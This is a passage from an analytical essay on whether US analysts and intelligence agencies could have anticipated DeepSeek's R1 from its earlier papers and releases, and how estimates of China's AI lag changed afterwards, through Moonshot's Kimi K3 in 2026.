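| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | Mathematical reasoning level with OpenAI's o1-preview |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | A general model comparable to GPT-4o |

The first interview, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), showed that DeepSeek existed and had a hedge fund behind it, but not whether it would be any good. The later papers are much better evidence. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) lists the methods behind V3 and R1. DeepSeek had published three of the most important by May 2024: its attention design, its mixture-of-experts design and its reinforcement learning algorithm.

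### What each release should have told an analyst

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek later used to train R1. The standard algorithm at the time trained a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer would score. GRPO instead compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers, which saves a lot of memory and computation. The DeepSeekMath model had only 7 billion parameters, but GRPO raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, close to GPT-4's 52.9%.

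From DeepSeekMath, an analyst should have concluded that DeepSeek could get good mathematical results from small models and had found a way to do reinforcement learning with less computation. But the paper gave little reason to expect R1. Shao and colleagues tested whether the training had taught the model anything new by having it answer each question many times. Its most common answer was right more often than before, but the chance that at least one answer was right had not improved. They inferred that the improvement came from favouring correct answers the model could already produce "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". They also capped answers at 1,024 tokens, too few for reasoning as long as R1's.

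In early 2024, a sensible reader could have taken GRPO for a useful way to save resources. It now looks like a landmark largely because R1 made it famous. *Beyond KL Divergence* (February 2026) cites at least five papers that propose variants or reinterpretations of it.

V2 was a stronger signal, and its main invention reduced memory use. As a language model writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In long conversations, this store fills much of a chip's memory and limits how many users a server can handle. V2's multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values into one short list of numbers. According to the V2 paper's abstract, the store was 93.3% smaller than that of DeepSeek's earlier 67-billion-parameter model, and V2 could produce text up to 5.76 times as fast.

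DeepSeek passed the saving on to customers. It charged about one yuan per million tokens, a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo according to *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*, ChinaTalk's translation of Liang's second interview. Zhipu (now Z.ai) cut the price of a basic model five days later. ByteDance then matched DeepSeek's price with its best model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang said that he had not meant to start a price war and that DeepSeek still made a small profit.

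Outsiders could check whether DeepSeek's low price meant it was selling at a loss. In the SemiAnalysis article *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, Patel and Nishball (2024) used DeepSeek's figure for how fast a server with eight H800s could produce text. At full capacity, such a server would earn about $50 an hour and cost about $15 an hour to run, so it would break even at 30% of capacity. The calculation relies on DeepSeek's own speed figure, but a server at full capacity would have lost money only if that figure were more than three times too high.

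V2 should also have prepared analysts for the cost of V3. It used 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token and trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, so the formula applied earlier to V3 gives

6 × 21 billion × 8.1 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4, as Patel and Nishball also found. According to the trend Ho and colleagues had published two months earlier, matching GPT-4 in May 2024 should have taken about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3 × 10²⁴ if efficiency was improving at the fastest rate in their range. V2 used a third of the lower figure. The comparison overstates V2's efficiency if V2 was weaker than GPT-4, which Epoch's wide range for its score allows. Still, anyone who multiplied two numbers from the paper could have learned, eight months early, much of what surprised people about DeepSeek's costs in January.

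Coder V2 contained no comparable invention. DeepSeek took a partly trained V2 and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens, 60% of them code and 10% mathematics, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*. VentureBeat reported the company's claim that Coder V2 was the first open model to beat GPT-4 Turbo at programming. The claim rested on standard benchmarks, so an analyst was right to discount it somewhat. Coder V2 was more useful as a sign of where the company was putting its effort.

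Liang gave the reason in July, when he said that mathematics and code, like the board game Go, were natural testing grounds for general intelligence because they are "closed, verifiable systems where high levels of intelligence can be self-taught". That closely matches R1-Zero, which learned from problems whose answers a program could check, and Liang said it two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. It was the closest DeepSeek came in public to announcing R1 before the autumn. But mathematics and code were one of three bets he named, along with natural language and models that handle images and sound, and ChinaTalk's English translation appeared only after the R1-Lite preview.

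With R1-Lite, analysts no longer had to infer much. On 20 November, DeepSeek (2024) announced that the model matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early version of o1, about ten weeks before. DeepSeek also published a graph in which R1-Lite's score rose steadily as it reasoned for longer. This property had made o1 new, so DeepSeek had evidently reproduced the method or something equivalent. It promised to release the weights.

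There were still good reasons for caution. Maginative noted that DeepSeek had not published detailed benchmarks or an account of R1-Lite's training. But people could try the model up to 50 times a day. One tester, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, found it equal to o1-preview on school competition problems but worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. R1-Lite might therefore have been a narrow mathematical specialist.

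V3 removed most of that doubt five weeks later, since it was a strong general model on which DeepSeek could repeat the training. It used V2's design on a larger scale, with a few additions. V3 learned to predict the next two tokens instead of one, which extracts more from the same text. Developers usually keep the router from overusing a few experts by adding a penalty that slightly harms the model's quality, but DeepSeek found a better way, adjusting the router's preferences directly. By the end of December, an analyst knew that DeepSeek had a good base model and a working reasoning method, and that it planned to give the result away. The analyst could not have known the month, but should no longer have been surprised by a model like R1.

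### Who noticed, and what they predicted

Several people saw the importance of these releases at the time. Patel and Nishball wrote on 7 May 2024 that V2 showed "Chinese companies are now competitive as well". They thought the V2 paper was probably the year's best for the detail it shared. Readers could easily have missed this because DeepSeek took up only a few paragraphs of an article about OpenAI and Microsoft.

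Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came closest to a forecast in *Import AI 372* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that "Made in China will be a thing for AI models", as it already was for electric cars and drones. He thought V2 showed that China had many capable teams despite the chip restrictions. But he compared V2 with open models such as Llama 3 and gave no date by which a Chinese company would reach the frontier.

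In June, the day after Coder V2 came out, Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information's *Americans Are Impressed with China's AI* that American researchers were increasingly telling her that pundits such as Schmidt underestimated their Chinese counterparts. In a passage later quoted by Institutional Investor, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that Coder V2 had impressed much of the global technology community. She mentioned its developers' claim to have beaten competitors at a fraction of the cost, despite the chip restrictions. Her passage covered both ability and price, the two surprises of January, though she was reporting what had already happened and not making a prediction.

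ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" in late 2024. Its enthusiasm was justified, but it also wrote that the latest R1 model had beaten o1 on several reasoning tests, when DeepSeek had compared only preview versions of the two models. A sceptical official who checked that claim would have found it exaggerated.

None of these writers said that a Chinese company would match o1 by a given date, so they deserve more credit for paying attention than for predicting what happened. Even Liang, who knew more than any of them, repeated in July the common view that China was one or two years behind, though he thought the more important gap was between originality and imitation. The LessWrong poster had believed that Chinese companies trailed by at least a year, and wrote on the day of the preview, "now I don't know what to think". That response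 was better than most because the poster treated the new model as evidence against an old estimate.

In a column written after the crash, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted, Thorbecke said DeepSeek's earlier models had "easily [fallen] through the cracks" because of American arrogance, the language barrier, separate social media and the shrinking number of foreign reporters in China. The language barrier probably did hide Liang's interviews, but it can't explain why people missed the papers, which were in English on the site where American laboratories post theirs. More likely, the people who read such papers were engineers looking for ideas, and few of them had reason to tell an official or an investor.

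### What the staff records add

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the 223 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers published between January 2024 and R1's release. It used OpenAlex, a catalogue of researchers' publications, citations and employers, which had employment or university records for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had at some point been at an American one, most of them for a single year.

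Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train leading AI researchers without American help, and that export controls cannot address this. In a June 2026 update, they added the V3.2 and V4 papers, which brought the total to 356 authors but barely changed the pattern. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (54%) had been only at Chinese institutions and 80 (30%) had some American experience.

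The first study appeared three months after R1, but four of the five papers it examined were public before R1, so an analyst could have done most of the work in December 2024. The analyst would have learned that China did not depend on researchers returning from Stanford or Google, but would not have picked out DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: The View from China* describes the company's preference for young recruits as similar to that of other Chinese laboratories, and Thorbecke made the same point about its start-up rivals. Zegart and Johnston compared DeepSeek's authors with OpenAI's but not with those of any other Chinese company, and without that comparison nobody can tell whether DeepSeek's staff were unusual.

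Their citation figures are even weaker evidence, because citations accumulate after a success and so are a poor way to predict one. They argue that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than the press had suggested, with a median of 249 citations, against 338 for researchers credited on OpenAI's o1 report. But they collected the data in February 2025, when R1 was already famous. By the update, the median had risen to 681, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's 2025 work.

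Author lists also differ from staff lists. V2's 156 authors include 31 people who labelled data and 18 who worked on business and compliance. V3's paper names 197 people, of whom 150 did research or engineering. ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider gave the same number of engineers for the company in January 2025. An analyst could therefore have estimated DeepSeek's size well from the job categories, but counting every name would have given a figure almost a third too high.

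Matching names to careers is harder, because many Chinese researchers share a name. OpenAlex lists DeepSeek authors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital and at Health First, a healthcare company in Florida, which are unlikely employers for the staff of a Hangzhou AI laboratory. It also shows Liang moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although his interviewer stressed that his background was entirely local. Liang said that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. He may have exaggerated, but some of the American careers in the study probably belong to other people. If so, the true share of researchers trained only in China is higher than 55%, which strengthens the main finding. The 55% figure could also be too high, because OpenAlex would miss a student who spent a year in America and published nothing there.

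Zegart and Johnston describe their five papers as all of DeepSeek's public research, but they omit *DeepSeekMath*, which offered a more telling clue. Three of its four core contributors were interns. Two of those interns, Zhihong Shao and Qihao Zhu, and the fourth contributor, Daya Guo, were also core contributors to Coder V2 four months later, and then to R1. In June 2024 an analyst could have seen that people who had worked out a form of reinforcement learning that needed less compute were moving from mathematics to code, though only an unusually attentive analyst would have thought this important.

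National counts of papers and citations would not have helped. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes alone have produced more than 840,000 works, so a dozen DeepSeek papers would not have been noticeable in a national total. National talent figures also conflict. China looked weak in Ding's 2023 count of universities with leading AI researchers, yet Thorbecke noted that nearly half of the world's top AI talent comes from China. Neither measure shows whether a country has 150 excellent engineers working in one place.

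### How many other laboratories looked as promising

One way to test the hindsight objection is to count the other Chinese laboratories that showed similar signs and see what became of them. *DeepSeekMath* reports MATH scores of 49.2% for Baichuan-3 and 47.9% for Zhipu's GLM-4, close behind DeepSeek's 51.7% and far ahead of GPT-3.5's 34.1%. Baichuan and Zhipu therefore belong on the list, as do Alibaba and 01.AI because of the Epoch scores given earlier.

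| Laboratory | Sign before R1 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V2, R1-Lite and V3 | R1, then V4 Pro, about eight months behind American models in 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5, about four months behind in September 2024 | Qwen3-Thinking, which passed o1's score in July 2025 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-4, close to GPT-4 in mathematics | GLM-5.2, about six months behind in 2026 |
| Baichuan | Baichuan-3, closer still | No later model among China's leaders |
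| 01.AI | Yi-34B, 11 months behind in November 2023 | No later model among China's leaders |
| Moonshot | A popular chatbot but no open model like V2 | Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3, each China's best at release |

Three of the five laboratories with strong early results went on to build models near the frontier, and two fell behind. An analyst who had raised an alarm about all five would have been right more often than wrong, which is better than the hindsight objection implies. But five cases are very few, and the list favours companies that people still remember. The analyst would also have missed Moonshot. *Are DeepSeek Moments the New Normal?* (Thorbecke, 2025) still called it little known in November 2025, when its K2 Thinking ranked second in the world on one independent index, ahead of DeepSeek's latest model.

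Predicting that some Chinese laboratory would come close was therefore much easier than predicting which one. Suppose that in the autumn of 2024 each of the five had a 30% chance of matching o1 within six months. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The true figure would be lower, since all five faced the same chip shortage and could have failed together. But an official worried about the American lead needed only the combined probability, and would have badly underestimated it by dismissing each company in turn as unlikely to succeed.

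How much DeepSeek stood out from other Chinese companies changed over time. In February 2024 it was one of several with good mathematics scores. After V2 it was the only one of them known for a new design; Liang's interviewer observed that most Chinese companies copied the structure of Meta's Llama. The R1-Lite preview put DeepSeek ahead in reasoning, but only briefly, as Alibaba released an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, later that month. Moonshot announced a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1 and also claimed to match o1. Without DeepSeek, another Chinese company might have surprised Americans in a similar way a few months later.

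Picking DeepSeek would not have been a lasting success either. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek Is Running Three AI Races at Once* that V4 landed "not with a bang but a whimper". Fortune (2026) compared the excitement over Moonshot's K3 that July to the panic over DeepSeek. In July 2024, Liang said that two or three of the six other Chinese start-ups building large models might survive. Two years later Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax were all still competing, so his forecast has held up rather well.

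## What US intelligence agencies and policymakers knew

By the end of 2024, anyone who had followed DeepSeek's papers could see that it was close to reproducing OpenAI's reasoning models. It is much harder to establish what the US government saw. Agencies' yearly reports on China show what they were willing to say publicly. Evidence of what officials privately believed comes mainly from a few people who spoke about it afterwards. Classified estimates from 2024 would be better evidence, but the public does not know whether any dealt with DeepSeek.

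### What the official reports said

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, publishes an annual threat assessment. The Pentagon sends Congress an annual report on China's armed forces. The table gives the main statement about Chinese AI in five of these reports, two published before R1 and three after.

| Report | Published | Main statement about Chinese AI |
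|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment 2024 | 11 March 2024 | Chinese companies lead the world in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance |
| Pentagon report 2024 | 18 December 2024 | China aims to overtake the West in AI research by 2025 and lead the world by 2030 |
| Threat assessment 2025 | March 2025 | China has a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030 |
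| Pentagon report 2025 | 23 December 2025 | Progress in 2024 narrowed the gap between Chinese models and the leading American ones |
| Threat assessment 2026 | 18 March 2026 | China is the "most capable competitor" and aims to displace the United States by 2030 |

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) listed Chinese strengths mostly in an older kind of AI, which recognises faces and voices. The agencies mentioned that Chinese researchers were excited about using generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, to discover drugs, but did not compare Chinese language models with American ones in that passage. They were more specific about hardware, judging that China would struggle to mass-produce the most advanced chips without a type of machine it could not buy.

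The Department of Defense wrote in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2024) that Chinese researchers led the world in some uses of AI, including natural language processing, the field that includes language models. It gave no evidence, and the claim may have referred to older tasks such as translation. If the department meant language models, it overestimated China by about a year, the opposite of Schmidt's error, since the best Chinese models of early 2024 trailed American ones by roughly that long.

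The same report gave Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei as examples of Chinese companies working on generative AI, but not DeepSeek, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs*. The examples appeared in a passage about how the Chinese military might use the technology to fake text, images and video. Alibaba was a good choice, as Qwen2.5 had shown that September.

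The wording of the annual threat assessments changed after R1, though less than one might expect. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares three years of assessments and finds AI far more prominent in the latest. The 2026 edition describes "robust progress" by other powers as a challenge to American advantages and says China is spreading AI quickly at home and abroad. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) lists technological challenges as one of the edition's three broad categories. In her prepared remarks to the Senate, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard ranked China first among America's competitors in AI but did not say how close it was.

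The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, first mentioned DeepSeek eleven months after R1, in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The report cites a mid-2024 DeepSeek paper on getting more out of a cluster of A100 chips as an example of how Chinese companies cope with a shortage of good hardware. It also states that DeepSeek and High-Flyer stockpiled about 50,000 Hopper chips of various types, the same number SemiAnalysis had published in January. The report gives no source for the figure. The statement would be the best confirmation so far if it came from the department's own intelligence, but it adds no evidence if the department took the number from the press.

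The sentence about a narrowing gap is the most useful of the five because it describes a change in how Chinese models compared with American ones. Judging by Epoch's scores, it was also correct. But readers couldn't tell from it how small the gap had become, since it could have narrowed from three years to two or from a year to a few months.

### Why the reports gave no numbers

None of the statements in the table gives a level of confidence or a figure in months for the lag of Chinese models, even though anyone could download those models. American agencies often provide numerical estimates and confidence levels on other subjects. Gabbard told the Senate that al-Qaeda probably has between 15,000 and 28,000 members, and that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. In its 2024 China report, the Pentagon estimated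 that Beijing had over 600 nuclear warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030. The 2024 threat assessment even listed which agencies favoured an infected animal as the origin of COVID-19 and which favoured a laboratory accident.

However, agencies have counted warheads for decades, while there was no standard unit for measuring a lag in AI. The threat assessment also concentrates on the most direct and serious dangers of the coming year, and a cheap chatbot from a hedge fund would have seemed minor beside Chinese missiles and Mexican drug cartels. These are fair reasons for leaving DeepSeek out of that document, but they don't explain why an agency interested in the American lead would not measure it somewhere else. In November 2024, Epoch published an estimate of the gap between open and closed models using only public data.

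Three of the five statements mainly describe what China wants. Beijing had announced in 2017 its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, so repeating it gave readers little new information. A useful estimate would have given the probability that China would reach that goal or an earlier milestone. The agencies' writing standards make this easy because they assign probabilities to common words, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 20–45% for "unlikely." If ODNI had written in the autumn of 2024 that a Chinese company was unlikely to match OpenAI's first reasoning model within six months, R1 would have counted against that forecast without discrediting it. The agencies could then have scored the forecast along with others like it.

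The timing of annual reports was another problem. The agencies used information up to 22 January 2024 for that year's threat assessment, which ODNI (2024) released seven weeks later. R1 came out almost exactly a year after that cut-off. The Pentagon's information was even older at publication. The Department of Defense's *2024 China Military Power Report* (2024) covers events only through early 2024, before V2, but is dated 18 December, four weeks after the R1-Lite preview and eight days before V3. Most of the fall in China's lag happened between editions. Even a well-written annual report would have needed an autumn update to give any warning of this surprise.

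### What OpenAI told officials

OpenAI had given officials a better estimate. Katrina Mulligan, who works on the company's relations with the military and intelligence agencies, told a Washington conference in June 2025 that her team had briefed senior officials before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, including people from the Department of Energy and the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors.

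That estimate was good. R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. By the newspaper's account, DeepSeek arrived about five months after the briefing, which took place on an unspecified earlier date. The estimate looks slightly too long only if one counts to R1-Lite, which came out 69 days, or 2.3 months, after o1-preview. R1-Lite was only a preview, but it arguably marks the point when DeepSeek caught up.

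Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to reproduce its breakthrough. She called this a jarring moment for OpenAI, its competitors and the government.

An estimate of a company's lead over all competitors measures how long it will take the first rival to catch up, whichever rival that is. An official who assumed that the runner-up would be Google or Anthropic, and that China was two years behind, would have heard nothing alarming in the briefing. If the official had asked OpenAI how likely the first rival was to be Chinese, even an answer of 10% or 20% would have been a useful warning that a Chinese equivalent might appear within half a year.

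Mulligan's account has weaknesses as evidence. She gave it five months after R1, when having been right flattered OpenAI, and it fits the company's interest in being the government's guide to the AI race. The newspaper does not quote any official who attended. But she also admitted that her company had missed the most important part, and people seldom invent such admissions. It would be useful to know whether anyone from OpenAI went back to the same officials in the two months between 20 November, when R1-Lite made the rival's identity fairly clear, and the release of R1.

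The Cipher Brief complained that rules on foreign intelligence collection discourage analysts from talking to American companies. That may well be true, but the rules did not stop a leading company from giving the White House its estimate in the briefing. If the intelligence agencies never heard the estimate, part of the reason was that policymakers did not pass it on.

### Who said they were surprised

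Zegart's unsourced statement that R1 surprised the CIA is the most direct claim about an intelligence agency. She is a well-connected scholar who studies intelligence, so the claim deserves some weight, but "the CIA" could mean its director, its China analysts or a few people she knew. In the same conversation with Economy, she said the prevailing view in Washington was that the United States was "really far ahead" in large language models.

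The Cipher Brief offers some evidence to the contrary. If Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot in the autumn of 2024, then some people in the national security establishment knew about the company before it was famous. But using a chatbot is not the same as assessing its capabilities. The essay relies on press reports and does not show that these employees were analysts or that they told anyone what they had found. The chatbot offered R1-Lite from 20 November, so an employee could have seen it reason through a mathematics problem and had no reason to report it.

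Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked in front of reporters, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" Senator John Cornyn said somebody had suggested to him that morning that China might be lying. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* reported both remarks on 29 January 2025. R1's weights had been public for nine days by then, so an agency with a suitable server could already have answered Warner's question. CAISI published the government's first detailed answer eight months later.

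Warner's open question does not show that the intelligence agencies had told him nothing. His committee oversees them and receives secret briefings, so he should have been among the first to hear of a warning. But he could not have repeated a secret briefing to reporters, and asking an open question would have let him comment without revealing one. Cornyn's remark is a little more informative, since he seems to have been relying on a conversation from the same morning.

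The White House added little. Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* reports that the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, had discussed the matter with the NSC earlier on 28 January, the day of her first briefing. She said the Biden administration "sat on its hands" while China developed its AI. Senator Ted Cruz also blamed Biden, but for holding back American companies. Neither complaint concerned what the intelligence agencies had reported, and both came from politicians with an obvious interest in treating R1 as an inherited problem.

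R1 came out on the day Donald Trump took office. The officials whom OpenAI had briefed the previous summer worked for Biden, and new presidents replace much of the NSC's staff. Any warning that was never written down would probably have been lost when those officials left. The new team had been in place for a week when the market fell, so its surprise is weak evidence about what the government as a whole had known.

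### What the agencies had been asked to find out

US intelligence agencies may have lacked an estimate of Chinese AI capabilities because nobody had asked them for one. President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, three months before R1. Among many other tasks, he gave the NSC's staff and ODNI 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities, to help agencies better identify and assess foreign intelligence threats to American AI companies and chipmakers. He also ordered an economic assessment of the American AI industry's competitive advantage and the risks to it.

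The first of these tasks was mainly about protecting American secrets from spies. The second came closer, because judging a competitive advantage requires looking at the competitors. But neither specifically required an assessment of how good Chinese models were or how soon one would match OpenAI's. The 90-day deadline was 22 January 2025, two days after both R1's release and the start of a new administration. Even if the review had made DeepSeek its top priority, its recommendations would have arrived too late. The memorandum also has a secret annex on matters including hostile uses of AI, which may contain a more relevant request.

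Congress had received a more urgent warning from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel whose members congressional leaders choose. The commission's top recommendation for 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. The commission clearly took Chinese competition seriously, but its recommendation was not an estimate of the gap between the two countries. A legislator could have fully agreed with it and still believed that the United States was two years ahead.

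The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more explicit. It called on the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI and the White House to prioritize collecting and sharing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. It also assigned CAISI to evaluate the capabilities of American and adversary systems and the state of international competition, and this assignment led to the test results described earlier. The Pentagon and ODNI were to keep comparing how far American and rival security services had adopted AI.

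The government wrote these tasks down six months after R1, which suggests that it did not consider the existing arrangements adequate, though someone may already have been doing the work. According to an essay in The Cipher Brief, ODNI had already created an Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology, but the essay calls it "fledgling" and says that most collection and analysis still went to traditional threats. At least one office therefore had a mandate broad enough to include DeepSeek, but it is unknown whether it had the staff or instructions to cover the company.

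### Where the warning could have broken down

Of the four points at which an assessment can fail, collection is the least likely to have failed in the last weeks of 2024. DeepSeek published its methods in English and let the public try R1-Lite. Chip purchases were harder to observe, but outsiders still learned a good deal. In June 2025, after R1's release, the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which organised the conference where Mulligan spoke, listed the addresses, status and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centres. Such a list would not have revealed DeepSeek's progress, but it shows that private researchers could collect the kind of information that agencies usually gather, so the agencies could not easily blame a simple lack of facts.

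There is little evidence of how US analysts interpreted DeepSeek's work. The Pentagon's 2025 report shows that someone in the department had read one of DeepSeek's 2024 papers, but not when. The report used the paper to illustrate a chip shortage, and it covers how China obtains hardware in much more detail than what Chinese models can do. If analysts also focused on hardware in 2024, they might have read the papers and concluded that DeepSeek was struggling with old chips. That would be the mistake Davis attributes to Washington, but one paragraph written a year later is weak evidence that analysts made it.

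The testimony best fits a failure to warn senior officials. Some people inside the government knew of DeepSeek, but senior officials in two administrations said it surprised them, and nothing in the published reports would have prepared a reader for R1. However, the public evidence would look the same whether analysts misjudged DeepSeek or judged it correctly but could not get anyone's attention. The breakdown therefore seems to have occurred somewhere between interpreting the evidence and telling senior officials, but the record does not show exactly where.

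The only good estimate that officials are reported to have received came from the OpenAI briefing, which did not mention China as the likely rival. It would be unfair to blame them for failing to act on it, although they could have asked a better question. It is also unclear what they should have done. By late November DeepSeek already had its chips and methods, and a president with two months left in office could have prepared allies, investors and Congress for the news but could hardly have prevented it.

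### What a classified estimate could change

Secret versions of some of these documents certainly exist. The law requires the Pentagon to submit its China report in both classified and unclassified form, and in its 2024 assessment ODNI offered to give policymakers more information in a classified setting. The secret Pentagon report may add little if it has the same early-2024 cut-off as the public one. Any shorter papers written between May 2024 and January 2025 would be far more revealing, and a judgment about what officials knew would depend on their contents.

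| What the files might show | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| A range that included a gap of a few months, sent to senior officials before R1 | The assessment was sound and its readers ignored it or forgot it |
| The same range in a paper that only specialists saw | The agencies failed to deliver the warning |
| A confident estimate that China was two or more years behind | The analysis failed |
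| Papers on DeepSeek's chips but no estimate of its models | The necessary estimate was missing |
| Nothing on DeepSeek at all | Collection failed, or nobody had made it a priority |

A paper's date would matter as much as its wording. A paper from June 2024 that took V2 seriously would be impressive. One from the second week of January 2025 would only repeat what DeepSeek had already published, and officials would have had a few days to read it during a change of government. The distribution list would also matter because it would show whether the NSC staff who heard OpenAI's estimate had an intelligence estimate of China to compare it with.

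Allied governments' files could also matter. Britain has had a government body for testing AI models since 2023, and its work with CAISI on Kimi K3 shows that the two countries now share assessments of Chinese models. That cooperation came a year and a half after R1, so it does not show what British officials knew or told their US counterparts in 2024.

The question is unlikely to be settled soon. The CIA released its Sputnik documents sixty years after the launch, and Houghton suspects that agencies choose such releases to protect themselves. The same suspicion would apply to releases about DeepSeek. One accurate memo, published alone, would prove only that one analyst had been right. To judge the agencies fairly, a historian would need everything they wrote about Chinese language models that year, including papers that dismissed DeepSeek or praised companies that are now forgotten.

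## Whether estimates made after January 2025 did better

Estimates improved after R1. By 2026 several groups were publishing estimates of the gap that were far more accurate than the earlier "two or three years", as would be expected if the mistakes of 2023 and 2024 came from not measuring it. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 still surprised much of Washington that July, so Chinese progress may also be inherently hard to foresee.

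### Expectations after R1

Most of the new estimates were about open-weight models, which anyone can test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag behind closed models of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones. It also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, so anyone who expected it to keep narrowing steadily after January 2025 would have been too optimistic about open models.

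Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open models from most of 2025 trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months, while V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 trailed it by 4 to 7 months in 2026. GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on short, separate tasks and nearly 7 months behind on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considered the simulated attack weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests.

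American AI leaders and policymakers settled on a somewhat longer lag. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reports that they "took comfort" in estimates of six to 12 months, such as CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind. These estimates were much better than Schmidt's "eternity", but CAISI's applied only to DeepSeek.

A gap measured by looking backward is also a poor guide to how long a lead will last. Epoch AI put the average shortfall of open models in early 2026 at 8 points on its index, equal to a lag of four months. scaling01 found that Moonshot was improving by 13.8 points a year, and at that pace it would take seven months to gain 8 points. Open models could therefore match the leading models' scores from four months earlier but need seven months to reach their current scores.

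In January 2026, shortly before the anniversary of R1's release, OpenAI warned that China might deliver another "seismic shock" and called the race "complex and challenging to forecast", according to The Star's *OpenAI expects another 'seismic shock' from China*. Many people were expecting a major DeepSeek model around the Lunar New Year in February. DeepSeek released V4 in April to a muted reception, and the shock came from Moonshot in July. OpenAI was right in a sense, but its warning could hardly have been wrong because it gave no date or probability.

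Such warnings are also easy to make, because many events could prompt one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* lists ten occasions between R1 and K3 that might have set off a similar panic, including the releases of Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.2. Another was the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, which disappointed some people so much that they thought America was slowing down.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) compares it with other models on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. When K3 was announced, Opus 4.8 had been out for seven weeks, Fable 5 for five weeks and Sol for one week.

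The table may slightly overstate K3's relative performance, because Moonshot built three of the tests and, in at least one test, requests that Fable 5 refused went to the weaker Opus 4.8. Moonshot still conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience".

A day later Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked K3 third in the world on its Intelligence Index, behind the same two models. K3 scored 57 points, up from 44 for K2.6. It cost an average of $0.94 per task in the index, far more than V4 Pro ($0.04) but less than Sol ($1.04) and Opus 4.8 ($1.80). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) said at the start that K3 might rival the best American systems "at a fraction of the cost", but noted further down that it was not cheap by Chinese standards. People were surprised mainly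 by what K3 could do, whereas in January 2025 price had been half of the surprise.

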